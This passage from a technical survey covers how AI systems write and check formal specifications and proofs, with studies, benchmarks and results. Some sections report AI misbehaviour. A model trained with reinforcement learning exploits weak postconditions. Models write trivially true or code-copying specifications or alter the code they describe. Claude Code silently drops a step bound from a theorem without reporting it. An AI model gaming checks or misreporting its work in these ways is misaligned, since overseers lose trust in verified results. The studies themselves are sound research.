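| Precondition excludes legitimate inputs | ψ is false for an input that the code has to handle | lo < hi excludes lo = hi, which a binary search can reach |

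If a postcondition is too strong, a correct program cannot meet it, so the proof fails and someone has reason to investigate. A postcondition that is too weak, or a precondition that is too strong, makes the proof easier instead. If no input can meet the precondition, every postcondition is provable.

A verifier can accept a specification whose precondition rejects every valid input. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined the output of Houdini, an older tool that generates candidate specifications from templates and deletes whatever the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulated. Houdini had the highest acceptance rate of any method in the study, but in 90.7% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input.

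A specification can also be too strict about inputs and too weak about outputs at the same time. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the task is to decide whether an array could have come from rotating a sorted array, as [4, 1, 2, 3] could. A draft specification required more than one element, which excluded legitimate arrays with one element or none. Its postcondition was that if the result is true, the array has the property. A function that always returns false satisfies this, because the postcondition restricts only true results. The postcondition should have required the result to be true if and only if the array has the property.

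### Checking against known outputs and known programs

Feng and colleagues built a system, LeetProof, that looks for such faults before anyone writes code. The inputs are a specification and about ten examples, each with an expected output. A language model writes both from the task description. For each example, the system then makes three checks:

1. The input meets the precondition.
2. The expected output meets the postcondition.
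3. No other output meets the postcondition. The system tries random values and small alterations of the expected output, such as flipping a truth value, adding to a number or deleting a list element.

For the draft above, one example was the array [1, 2, 3] with the expected result true. It passed the first two checks. The third showed that false also meets the postcondition, and the system returned this as a counterexample. This example cannot expose the bad precondition, because that would take an array with fewer than two elements.

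The third check works only if every input has a single right output. It would wrongly flag a search function that may return any matching position. More seriously, the model may misread the task in the same way when it writes the examples and the specification, and then the two will agree.

Feng and colleagues ran the system on 188 tasks from VERINA, a benchmark with human-written Lean specifications. An automated prover showed that 150 of the generated specifications were equivalent to the human ones, and the researchers inspected the other 38 by hand. They judged the human specification to be at fault in 16 cases, found harmless differences in the precondition in 14, and considered three task descriptions ambiguous. Of the remaining five, two imposed a restriction the task did not ask for, such as a rule for breaking ties, and three were wrong but had passed because their examples happened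 to satisfy the mistaken restriction. Checking against examples had caught only two of the seven errors that a language model acting as reviewer missed.

It did better on the human-written specifications. Using the benchmarks' own examples and no language model, the three checks found faults in 13 of VERINA's 189 specifications and 18 of the 161 in CLEVER, a similar benchmark, within a day on a laptop. The prover helped find three more in VERINA, bringing its total to 16. Most of the faults were postconditions that were too weak. About 10% of the specifications were faulty even though specialists had written them as the standard for other people's work, so specifications that get less attention may have more errors.

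A specification can also be tested against whole programs instead of examples. A good one should accept what a known correct program returns and reject what a known wrong one returns. For a bug fix, the old version is the wrong program, and Amrollahi and colleagues used it in their bug-separating specifications. Lahiri reports a larger test on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. Postconditions that language models wrote from plain-language descriptions caught one in eight of the bugs.

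A correct program to test the specification against is harder to find than an incorrect one, because the patch's correctness is still in doubt. The old version can serve as a reference on inputs it handled correctly, but someone has to supply the right answers for the rest. A specification that rejects one wrong program, like the one for SymPy's derangements, may still be too weak, because other programs can be wrong in different ways.

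### Mutating the code or its outputs

If no wrong programs are available, a tool can generate them from the code, each with one small fault, such as `<` in place of `<=`. The tool then tries to verify each faulty version against the specification and reports the share that fail. A weak specification accepts many of the faulty versions.

Misu and colleagues illustrate this with `changeCase`, a Java method that switches a letter between upper and lower case and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote this specification for it:

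- precondition: the character lies between `A` and `z`
- postcondition: if the character is a lowercase letter, the result lies between `A` and `Z`

The verifier accepted it, but the postcondition allows `a` to become `Q` and doesn't restrict the result for capital letters. The precondition also excludes characters such as `+` that the method handles correctly.

This specification scored 0.36 when tested with 33 faulty versions of the method. An empty specification scored 0.09, because verification of faulty code can fail for unrelated reasons. An exact specification scored 0.94, the highest possible score, since two of the 33 changes did not change what the method does. The scores rank the three specifications correctly but do not show what to repair. Removing the bad precondition fixed one of this specification's two faults but raised its score only from 0.36 to 0.39.

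Misu and colleagues therefore alter outputs instead of code, and score the two clauses separately:

| Score | A low value means |
| --- | --- |
| Share of correct outputs that the postcondition accepts | The postcondition is too strong |
| Share of altered outputs that the postcondition rejects | The postcondition is too weak |
| Share of valid inputs that the precondition admits | The precondition excludes legitimate inputs |
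| Share of inputs on which the method fails that the precondition excludes | The precondition admits too much |

The tool Spec-Harness replaces a method's body with fixed inputs and outputs, then has the verifier try to prove that the specification accepts them or that it rejects them. If the verifier can prove neither, the case does not count. Each method gets five valid examples, with up to five altered outputs for each.

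One study scored 14,934 Java method specifications that two older tools and three approaches based on language models had produced and a verifier had accepted. In 22.7% of the specifications, the method had no postcondition, and in 5.6% the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe. Only 35.6% reached 0.75 on both postcondition scores.

That last figure is approximate. Two PhD students rated 100 of the specifications without seeing the scores, and they agreed with the tool on whether a specification was adequate for 67 of them. Most of the disagreements concerned preconditions that rejected valid inputs. The older method of mutating code tracked the students' completeness ratings more closely on the 55 specifications where both methods applied. But only 27% of the failures it counted came from a postcondition that rejected the faulty code, while the rest were timeouts and other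 verification problems.

Separate scores are most useful to a system that can act on them. Misu and colleagues gave Spec-Harness to coding agents as a tool and tested the resulting specifications on examples the agents had not seen. With the tool, the share of tasks on which OpenAI's Codex reached the same threshold rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on another. Anthropic's Claude Code improved from 52% to 62% on the first benchmark and from 23% to 28% on the second. However, the share of Claude Code's specifications that verified fell from 86% to 74% and from 68% to 45%, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove in a limited number of attempts.

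Spec-Harness gets its correct outputs by running a reference implementation. This is reasonable on a benchmark, where the implementation is known to be right. If an unreviewed patch were used as the reference, a high score would only show that the specification describes what the patch does, including any bugs.

### Specifications that copy the bug

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied what happens when a model sees faulty code while writing a specification. They took 500 programming-contest problems with 1,403 C programs by human contestants, 903 of them incorrect. They gave three language models the problem statement and a program, without indicating whether the program was correct, and each model wrote a specification in ACSL, a notation for specifying C programs. The verifier Frama-C then checked the program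 against the specification. An incorrect program should fail this check if the specification is faithful to the problem statement.

A program's failure to meet a specification proves little by itself, because a wrong specification can also cause the failure. Wang and colleagues therefore ran each incorrect program on up to 40 test cases, using the specification as a run-time check, and compared the check's results with the correct answers.

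| Outcome for the 903 incorrect programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful, and the program fails verification | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Unfaithful, but the program still fails | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Follows the faulty code, so the program passes | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Too weak to expose the bug, so the program passes | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Unclassified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
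| Not valid ACSL | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the programs. The three models also wrote 83, 33 and 69 dangerous specifications, which the incorrect program passes. More than half of each model's dangerous specifications described what the faulty code did. Advice to write stronger postconditions would not help with those, because they can describe the program precisely and still be wrong.

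The classification agreed only moderately with human labels on a sample, and some of GPT-5.5's 303 unclassified specifications may be good ones that were too elaborate for the run-time check. The models also ran without their reasoning modes, which probably lowered the results.

Verification favors specifications that copy the code. For correct programs, 22.7% of the models' specifications verified when the models saw only the code, compared with 18.5% when they also saw the problem statement. One task was to count the cells in a diamond-shaped figure of order n, and the program returned 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. When it also had the problem statement, it defined the count step by step, as the problem did, and the solver could not prove that the definition and the formula agree. The second specification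 was more useful, because the copied one would have verified just as easily if the formula had been wrong.

Repeated repair with feedback from the verifier raised the share of successful specifications from 18.5% to 24.3% for correct programs and from 25.0% to 29.5% for incorrect ones. But a repair can also move the specification towards the faulty code. GPT-5.5's successes on incorrect programs fell from 256, when it first reasoned from the problem statement alone, to 251 after further repairs.

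Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, which reasons about a program step by step in English without proving anything. On 557 of the programs, it was much better than the formal method at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. The scoring was strict for the formal method, which lost credit whenever a correct program went unproved or an incorrect one failed for the wrong reason. Even so, a specification of doubtful origin can be worse evidence than a careful informal reading.

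### Translating the specification back into English

Most of these checks use the request only for examples, if at all. Comparing the specification with the request is more direct, but a language model that has just read "sort the list" is biased toward interpreting the specification as a description of sorting and may overlook what is missing.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses two models to check whether a formal specification matches the request. The first describes in English what the specification guarantees, without seeing the request. The second compares this description with the request and decides whether they express the same guarantee. It returns a verdict and, if the two differ, an explanation.

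One request was to remove the front element of an array, but the Dafny postcondition required the result to equal `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which leaves out the last element instead. One model described the postcondition in English as "all elements except the last one", and a second model reported that this contradicted the request. The mistake is easier to notice in English, where "last" conflicts with "front", than in code, where the slice bounds are off by one.

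To measure how well this works, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal statement. Of these, 362 are Dafny contracts for textbook programs. The rest are competition mathematics problems, with 1,296 statements in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq. In some pairs the request and the statement match, and in the others one of the two has been altered to create a mismatch. Some program still verifies against each of the 182 mismatched Dafny contracts.

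A model could score well on such a test just by detecting which statements look edited. Amster and colleagues therefore rewrote 1,029 of the 1,854 matching statements without changing their meaning, for example by adding a condition that is always true. The table gives the average of the percentage of matching pairs accepted and the percentage of mismatched pairs rejected.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
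| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model sees the request and the specification | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because claimcheck's second model also receives that list. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On Dafny, claimcheck missed 5.5% of the mismatched contracts and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the good ones. On Lean, it caught 88.4% of the mismatches, while the single model with the list caught 95.9%.

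Withholding the request from the first model seems to matter. When that model could see it, the share of mismatches caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. But the benefit shrinks with better models. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.4 to 94.8 in a single call, and a version of claimcheck that used it as the judge came within a point of the single call with the list. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison on Lean statements in which back-translation did clearly worse than direct comparison. Back-translation may mainly help weaker judges.

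The benchmark is also easier than real work. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of the mismatched statements are simple negations of the originals, and every item is short enough to read in one go. Back-translation also can't detect an ambiguity that appears in both the request and the description. If the first model describes a specification as "removes duplicates from the list", that description will match the request whichever meaning of the phrase the specification uses.

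### Asking about distinguishing examples

The person who made the request could clear up that ambiguity in a moment, if someone asked the right question. TiCoder, which Lahiri developed with colleagues, looks for such questions as follows:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs for the request.
2. The system finds an input on which the candidates disagree.
3. It shows the user that input with one of the outputs, and the user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined".
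4. It discards the candidates that contradict the answer, and keeps the approved examples as tests.

Given a request to find the elements two lists share, TiCoder might prompt the user to say whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers no rules out every program that keeps repeated elements. The same procedure works for specifications. To choose between a specification that requires `lo ≤ mid ≤ hi` and one that requires the exact midpoint, the user only needs to say whether `mid` = 0 is acceptable when `lo` = 0 and `hi` = 2.

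In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. The effect is large, but the study was small and used benchmark problems. It also measured how well people judged code, so it is only indirect evidence about specifications.

The method finds an ambiguity only when the candidates disagree about it, so it misses any misreading they all share. Sampling many candidates also takes a lot of compute for long programs. The user's answers settle only the inputs shown, and someone still has to decide what those answers imply for other inputs.

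### Training against weak specifications

A model can find weak specifications during training without anyone pointing them out. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A verifier seems an ideal source of scores because it is automatic and unlikely to accept an invalid proof.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write Dafny code for fixed specifications. The model earned full reward for code that verified and partial reward for code that only compiled. Its average reward on tasks held back from training rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

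Tan then looked at the model's answers to five tasks that the system had logged throughout training. One was a packing problem whose only postcondition was `result >= 0`. The model returned 0, which met the specification but would not be acceptable in a patch. In another task, the specification contained a helper function that computed the required area, and the model called it. That is a flaw in the exercise rather than in the specification, since a patch that returned the right area by calling an existing function would be acceptable.

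Five tasks are too few to show how much of the gain came from such shortcuts. Tan then had a language model rate a broader set of 2,334 tasks for faithfulness, leaked solutions and difficulty, and kept 1,149. In a new run on these, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Some of the difference from the earlier run must come from harder tasks, because the filter also removed the easiest ones.

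Tan's model could not change the specifications. A model that writes its own can earn the reward more simply by using the postcondition `true`, which holds for every program. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by making the reward for a verified specification depend on how many wrong outputs it rejects.

Their example is a function `Max` that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. They compare two specifications:

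- Specification A requires a non-empty array and guarantees a result at least as large as every element.
- Specification B has no precondition. It guarantees a result at least as large as every element and, if the array is not empty, one that occurs in the array.

| Input | Wrong output | Specification A | Specification B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
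| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| [] | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

Both specifications verify, but A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.75. To reach 1, the model has to add that the result for an empty array is −1. A specification that excludes the empty array also loses points, because it doesn't rule out the wrong output for that input.

On programs unlike those in training, a model trained this way wrote specifications that verified about 50% more often than those of a model trained only to imitate examples, and that scored 26% higher at rejecting wrong outputs (both relative gains). But Huang and colleagues create the wrong outputs by running the program and changing what it returns. If `Max` had a bug, its wrong result would count as correct, and the reward would favor a specification that describes the bug.

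### Who decides what counts as correct

Lahiri argues that writing down intent in checkable form, which he calls intent formalization, should become its own research program. Coding agents now produce more code than people can read, and a verifier needs a specification to check code against. In his view, how complete the specification should be depends on the project. A few tests at the points where a request is ambiguous may be enough for one project, while another needs full contracts and proofs. The most complete specifications let a tool generate the code from them. A system called 3DGen has done this for 20 network data formats, starting from the prose of the published standards.

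Much of Lahiri's evidence comes from work he took part in, and he notes that most of it concerns benchmark problems. He also lists changes to existing code as an unsolved problem. A request for a patch describes what should change, but information about what should stay the same is scattered across the existing code, tests and documentation.

A common argument for specifications is that they are often shorter than code and therefore easier to review. For example, a list is correctly sorted if its elements are in order and are the same elements as before, whichever algorithm sorted it. Once someone has approved that statement, they don't need to read the algorithm.

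Even a short specification can be hard to check. Lahiri describes a specification for the shared elements of two arrays that expert reviewers had labelled strong. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, with no repetitions, so an empty result always satisfied it. The specification used the symbol for "implies" where it needed the one for "if and only if". Reviewers have to notice what a specification leaves out, and people are bad at this. When Ma and colleagues audited the specifications in SWE-Proof, they checked for omissions of this kind, called coverage failures in this reference. Other specifications are long. An exact one for `changeCase` needs a case for every branch of the method, so it is hardly simpler than the code.

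The argument for reviewing specifications is therefore stronger when reviewers have help. Automated checks caught the error in the shared-elements specification, and an English description or a few examples of outputs it accepts and rejects would probably have exposed it too. Reviewers can use the same aids on code, but with a specification they can also test which outputs would be allowed beyond those a particular program produces.

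Others object that many systems have no stable specification to review. People often find out what they want from a program by using it, and they change their minds. Lahiri himself asks what a postcondition would mean for a machine-learning pipeline. Nearly all the measurements above come from contest problems and textbook functions, which are unusually well defined, so error rates on ordinary software may well be higher.

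This objection is convincing against complete specifications, but less so against partial ones. One can require that a web shop never charge a customer twice for one order without knowing everything else the shop should do. Similarly, one can prove that a patch leaves behavior outside the reported fault unchanged without describing the whole system. However, such specifications leave most of the program's behavior unconstrained.

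It is still unclear whose intention the specification should capture. Lahiri's answer is the user's, which works when one person asks for a function and then uses it. But a patch to a shared library involves the person who reported the bug, the maintainers, and everyone whose code calls the library, and they may disagree. Documentation can settle the dispute, as in the scikit-learn case, but often it is missing or is itself wrong.

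If nobody decides what the request leaves open, the AI system decides by default. In two of the specifications that Feng and colleagues examined, the task allowed several answers, but the model added a rule that allowed only one. In a patch, a rule like this could break code that relied on another permitted answer, and the proof would still go through. The project therefore has to name someone with the authority to accept the specification, and show that person where the model made a choice that the request had left open.

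## How AI systems write the proofs

Once someone has accepted the specification, an AI system has to prove that the code meets it. Language models rarely manage this on the first try, so they run the checker on a draft proof, read its report and revise, sometimes hundreds of times. A bad draft wastes time and money but does little other harm, because the checker rejects it.

### From a first draft to an accepted proof

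Wang, Guanciale and colleagues (2025), in *Dissect-and-Restore*, discuss a loop that shows how this works. In simplified form, it adds up a list of integers `xs` in Dafny:

```
curr := 0;
for end := 0 to |xs| {
  curr := curr + xs[end];
}
```

The postcondition is curr = sum(xs). The specification defines sum recursively. The sum of an empty list is 0, and the sum of any other list is its first element plus the sum of the rest.

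Suppose the model's first draft contains only the code and the postcondition. Dafny rejects it, because it knows almost nothing about what a loop does unless an invariant tells it. The model therefore adds the invariant

curr = sum(xs[..end])

where xs[..end] means the first `end` elements. Dafny now has three things to prove:

1. The invariant holds before the first pass. It does, since both sides are 0.
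2. If the invariant holds before a pass, it also holds after the pass.
3. When the loop finishes, the invariant implies the postcondition. It does, since `end` is then the length of the list and xs[..end] is the whole of `xs`.

Dafny fails to prove step 2. For xs = [3, −1, 4], the last pass requires sum([3, −1, 4]) = sum([3, −1]) + 4. The definition of sum removes elements from the front, so it turns the left side into 3 + sum([−1, 4]), and sum([3, −1]) never appears.

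The model can respond to the error by stating the missing fact as a lemma: the sum of a non-empty list is the sum of everything before the last element, plus the last element. The proof is by induction on the length of the list. With one element, both sides equal that element. A longer list has a first element a, a middle part m and a last element z, and the proof may assume the lemma for shorter lists:

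| Step | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| sum(a, m, z) = a + sum(m, z) | Definition of sum |
| = a + sum(m) + z | The lemma, applied to the shorter list (m, z) |
| = sum(a, m) + z | Definition of sum |

For Dafny to accept the proof, the model also has to assert that removing the first element and then the last leaves the same list as taking the middle slice in one step. The solver can prove this, but it only attempts to when the assertion is present.

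If the specification defined sum by removing elements from the end, the definition would match the loop and the lemma would be unnecessary. Wang, Guanciale and colleagues advise against this shortcut because they think people should write the specification that is easiest to read and let AI do the extra proof work. That is good advice for patches too, since a reviewer has to read the specification but can rely on the checker to verify the proof.

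Longer proofs need many lemmas. Lean and Rocq can check a file even if some of its proofs have gaps, which are marked `sorry` in Lean and `Admitted` in Rocq. A model can therefore state five lemmas, confirm that the main theorem follows from them, and then try to prove them. The proof is complete once no gaps remain.

The loop of generating a proof, checking it and revising it is a few years old. In 2023, Baldur generated whole Isabelle proofs and tried to repair those that failed. AutoVerus later used verifier feedback to annotate Rust code. Since then, models have become able to keep working for longer and make better use of the checker's reports.

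AI systems complete many more proofs when they can see the checker's error messages. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that solved 176 of the 189 tasks in Verina, a Lean benchmark. It solved only 110 when it was told whether the checker had accepted a draft but not shown the error messages or open goals. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with open-weight models in Dafny. GPT-OSS 120B solved none of 11 problems from the description alone, but solved nine when it was also given function signatures and the verifier's error messages. The test was very small. Because the models wrote their own specifications, the researchers also ran the programs on test cases. Feedback also helps during training. In Tan's later experiments, training over several rounds of verifier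 feedback raised a model's pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

During repair, each fix can also cause a new error, and the record of failed attempts fills the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, built EasyProver to avoid this. Its main agent hands lemmas or alternative strategies to sub-agents, each with its own copy of the project. A sub-agent may need dozens of attempts, but it can return just the finished lemma. EasyProver also tries several tactics (commands that carry out a proof step) at once and reports only the one that works. In one example, the successful tactic took about 30 tokens and the full record of attempts about 30,000. The hardest proofs used more than 300 sub-agents.

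### Code that is easy to prove

The difficulty of a proof depends on the code as well as the specification. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two functions that return the largest element of a non-empty list. One recursively finds the largest element of the rest of the list and compares it with the first element. The other goes through the list once and keeps the largest value so far. Both have the same postcondition, which is that the result must occur in the list and be at least as large as every element.

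For the recursive version, the proof follows the code case by case. This does not work for the version that carries the best value so far, because the postcondition may be false for the remaining list. With [5, 2, 3], for example, the best value after the first element is 5 and the remaining list is [2, 3]. The function will return 5, which does not occur in [2, 3]. The proof needs a more general statement, which the specification does not suggest: for any starting value, the result is either that value or an element of the list, and is at least as large as the starting value and every element.

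When a model writes the code first, a problem may show up only after much failed work on the proof. P³ has the model sketch the code and the proof together, compare several plans, and write out the best one. Across four models and three benchmarks, this raised the share of tasks solved by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points over the better of two simpler methods. Planning the proof along with the code raised the share by 3.3 to 8.3 points over planning the code alone.

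However, the code that is easiest to prove correct may be bad code. For example, a model could search a sorted array by checking every element in turn, which is easier to prove correct than binary search. P³ therefore rejects plans that ignore instructions about which algorithm to use or how fast it must be.

Patches also leave less choice in how the code is structured, because most of it already exists and maintainers may not want it rewritten. Prometheus, the system in *Dissect-and-Restore*, gets around this by temporarily restructuring the code. It might move an inner loop into its own function, prove that function correct, and transfer the proof to the original code. Prometheus verified 86% of the tasks in a set its makers assembled, compared with 68% without the restructuring. On tasks with complex specifications, the rates were 69% with restructuring and 30% without it.

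### Solvers and kernels

The loop looks much the same for every verifier, but what the model writes and what it learns from a failure do not.

| | Dafny, Verus, SPARK | Lean, Rocq, Isabelle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model writes | Annotations in the code, such as invariants and assertions | A separate proof, usually as a list of tactics |
| What does the routine steps | An SMT solver | Tactics that the model chooses |
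| Report after a failure | The condition that the solver could not prove, or a time-out | The step that failed, with the open goal and the facts available |
| Common trouble | The solver needs a hint about something obvious | Names and the order of goals change as the proof grows |
| What the user must trust | The tool that derives the verification conditions, and the solver | The kernel and any axioms |

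Solver-based verifiers need much less text when they work. The summing loop needed an invariant, one lemma and an assertion, and the solver handled all the arithmetic. When verification fails, it is often hard to see why. A time-out may mean that the code is wrong, that an invariant is too weak, or that the solver spent its time on useless steps. The solver's formulas are also two steps removed from the code. Dafny, for example, translates a program into an intermediate language called Boogie, and Boogie produces the formulas for the solver Z3.

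Solver proofs can also be unstable. The solver uses rules of thumb to order its search, and a small change elsewhere in a file may alter that order. A condition that took two seconds to prove may then time out, although nothing relevant has changed. Proof scripts in Lean and Rocq can break when somebody renames a lemma or updates a library, but the failure usually points to a particular step.

The receiver of a patch has less to trust with a kernel-based system, but the program must be in the system's own language, and most patches are not. Verus works on Rust, and SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada. Rust code must be translated before Lean or Rocq can be used to prove anything about it, and an error in the translation could make the proof apply to a slightly different program.

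### What the benchmarks ask for

Scores for "verified code" can come from quite different tasks. In some benchmarks the model can write code that suits the proof, while in others it is given the code and writes only the proof.

| Benchmark | What the model receives | What it must produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verina, 189 Lean tasks | A description, a function signature and a specification | Code and proof |
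| VeriBench, 153 Lean tasks | A function signature and a specification | Code and proof |
| Vericoding benchmark, in Dafny, Verus and Lean | A specification | Code and proof |
| DafnyBench and Verus-Bench | A specification and code | The missing annotations |
| CoqStoq (Rocq) and miniCodeProps (Lean) | Code and a theorem about it | Proof |
| Lean4Commit0, 108 libraries | Signatures and theorems for several related functions | Code and proofs |
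| VeriSoftBench | A theorem in an existing Lean repository | Proof |

The tasks that supply the code are closest to producing a patch certificate, and recent systems do well on them. Agarwal and colleagues report solving 88 of the 100 hardest DafnyBench tasks, 149 of the 150 Verus-Bench tasks and 97 of the 100 hardest CoqStoq tasks. The best earlier published results on the same tasks were 52, 137 and 28.

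The vericoding benchmark combines collections of uneven quality. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) uses 423 tasks from three of its Lean collections, including Verina. It excludes six others because language models had translated their specifications from ordinary documentation or informal Python, or because some of the material came from code scraped from GitHub. On a pilot set from the benchmark, Tan raised one model's pass rate from 46.2% to 69.2% by splitting tasks into smaller goals and adding a step to revise failed proofs.

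Most of these tasks concern a single small function. Repository-scale sets such as VeriSoftBench and Lean4Commit0 are more realistic, because a proof may depend on definitions in other files or on how several functions work together. For example, Lean4Commit0 includes a configuration library in which a higher-precedence value must override a lower-precedence one. Proving this requires reasoning about what `get` returns as well as what `set` does. Tan built another repository-scale benchmark from a verification project for a Rust cryptography library, and his preliminary results on it were weak.

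### Code that passes tests but has no proof

Amrollahi and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, measured how often a model can prove the code it has just written. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each task in Verina and VeriBench and asked for one program. The benchmarks include a reference program and its proof, but the models did not see them. Each answer then went through four stages:

1. Lean checks that the code is well formed. The model gets up to three retries.
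2. Lean runs the benchmark's tests.
3. If the code passes, the same model tries to prove that it meets the specification. It has 50 attempts and sees Lean's errors after each.
4. If that fails, the model has 50 attempts to prove that the code violates the specification on some permitted input.

| Outcome | Verina, Opus 4.6 | Verina, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
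| Proved correct | 29 (15.3%) | 35 (18.5%) | 1 (0.7%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Proved incorrect after passing the tests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 113 (59.8%) | 101 (53.4%) | 59 (38.6%) | 43 (28.1%) |
| Failed a test | 10 (5.3%) | 8 (4.2%) | 61 (39.9%) | 52 (34.0%) |
| Never well formed | 37 (19.6%) | 45 (23.8%) | 32 (20.9%) | 57 (37.3%) |

Opus 4.6 wrote 142 Verina programs that passed their tests, but it could prove only 29 of them correct, about one in five. On VeriBench, it proved one of 60.

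These figures measure how often a model could prove its code correct, not how often tests let bugs through. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the other programs were probably correct, and they found no errors in the ones they inspected. The lack of counterexamples is only weak evidence of this, because finding one is also difficult. The model has to guess an input that exposes the fault, then prove that the input is permitted and that the result is wrong.

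It also allowed only a fairly simple form of the loop, in which each call could return at most 4,096 tokens. Amrollahi and colleagues expected a stronger prover to do better, and later results on Verina bear this out:

| System | Model | Result on the 189 Verina tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford pipeline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 proved |
| Stanford pipeline | GPT-5.1 | 35 proved |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 136 proved |
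| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 149 proved |
| Inductive Deductive Synthesis | Mainly GPT-5.4 | 176 proved |
| EasyProver | Claude Fable 5 | 189 proved or refuted |

Opus 4.6 produced 29 proofs in the Stanford experiment and 149 as a coding agent, when it could edit files, run Lean when it chose, and rewrite the code if the proof went badly. The budgets also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one cause. But it does show that the 15.3% was mostly a result of how the Stanford experiment ran the model, and is not the limit of what AI systems can prove.

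The last row is not quite comparable with the others. EasyProver's score counts a task as resolved if the system proves either the statement or its negation, but refuting a statement does not produce a verified program. The benchmark's faults, including the 16 faulty specifications that Feng and colleagues found, also affect high scores on Verina. Scores are now so close to the maximum that Verina can no longer distinguish the best systems. The Stanford result on VeriBench may be just as outdated, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test their system on that benchmark.

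### Proofs of thousands of lines

CertiRocq is a compiler for programs written in Rocq's own language, and researchers have proved much of it correct. One of its steps names every intermediate result, so that `f(g(x))` becomes `let y = g(x) in f(y)`. An attempt to prove by hand that this step preserves the meaning of programs had been abandoned because the proof was so complicated. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) asked Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to write the proof.

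The finished proof has 7,783 lines and took about 96 hours. In that time, Claude Code compiled Rocq files 872 times and received 114 prompts. Many just told it to continue or gave it the next task, but a few explained in English how to get past a difficult case. Paraskevopoulou wrote no proofs by hand, apart from correcting two tactics near the end of one file. Nobody recorded the hours of human supervision, so the saving in labor is uncertain.

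Claude Code also had a template, a 5,294-line proof that a related compiler step is correct, which experts had spent several months writing. The new proof uses the same technique. Claude Code stalled when Paraskevopoulou first asked it to finish the abandoned proof, but succeeded after starting again with instructions to follow the template.

The most worrying episode concerned proving that if a program never finishes, its compiled version doesn't either. The template's method requires the compiled program to take at least as many steps as the original. Here it can take fewer, because a simple function call takes three steps before the transformation and two after it. Claude Code dropped the bound on the number of steps from the theorem without reporting the problem, and Paraskevopoulou noticed only when a later theorem needed the bound. The published result covers only programs that finish.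 Paraskevopoulou's later essay, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), reports that language models have since helped extend it to those that don't.

The same essay mentions two larger projects. A team at Microsoft used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures in F*, a language that relies on an SMT solver, and produced over 100,000 lines of proof in weeks. In less than a month, Ilya Sergey used AI coding assistants to produce a 39,000-line Lean proof about the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects programs that use references to data unsafely, and the proof is about the language's rules, not any particular program. The essay doesn't say how much of either project people did. Line counts are a poor measure of achievement because AI-written proofs tend to be wordy. Paraskevopoulou suspects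 that the CertiRocq proof is wordy, since its main file is about twice as long as the human-written one.

Agarwal and colleagues explain more clearly what people did. People wrote the specifications, and the system wrote both the program and the proof without further help. The programs were key-value stores, which save data under names and keep copies on several machines. Messages between the machines can arrive late or out of order, so a client may see old data. Each specification rules out some unexpected results. Under causal consistency, for example, if Bob reads a message from Alice and then posts a reply, anyone who sees the reply must also be able to see Alice's message.

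Inductive Deductive Synthesis develops the code and the proof together and checks both after every small step. If the proof stops making progress, a separate agent suggests new lemmas, and if that doesn't help, it proposes a new design. Agarwal and colleagues compared it with Codex and Claude Code under the same instructions and budget, with three runs per specification:

| What the store guarantees | Lines produced | Hours | Cost | Successful runs: new system / Codex / Claude Code |
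| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clients see their own writes | 622 | 2 | $52 | 3 / 3 / 3 |
| A client's writes take effect in order | 722 | 3 | $58 | 3 / 2 / 3 |
| Both of the above | 958 | 5 | $93 | 3 / 0 / 1 |
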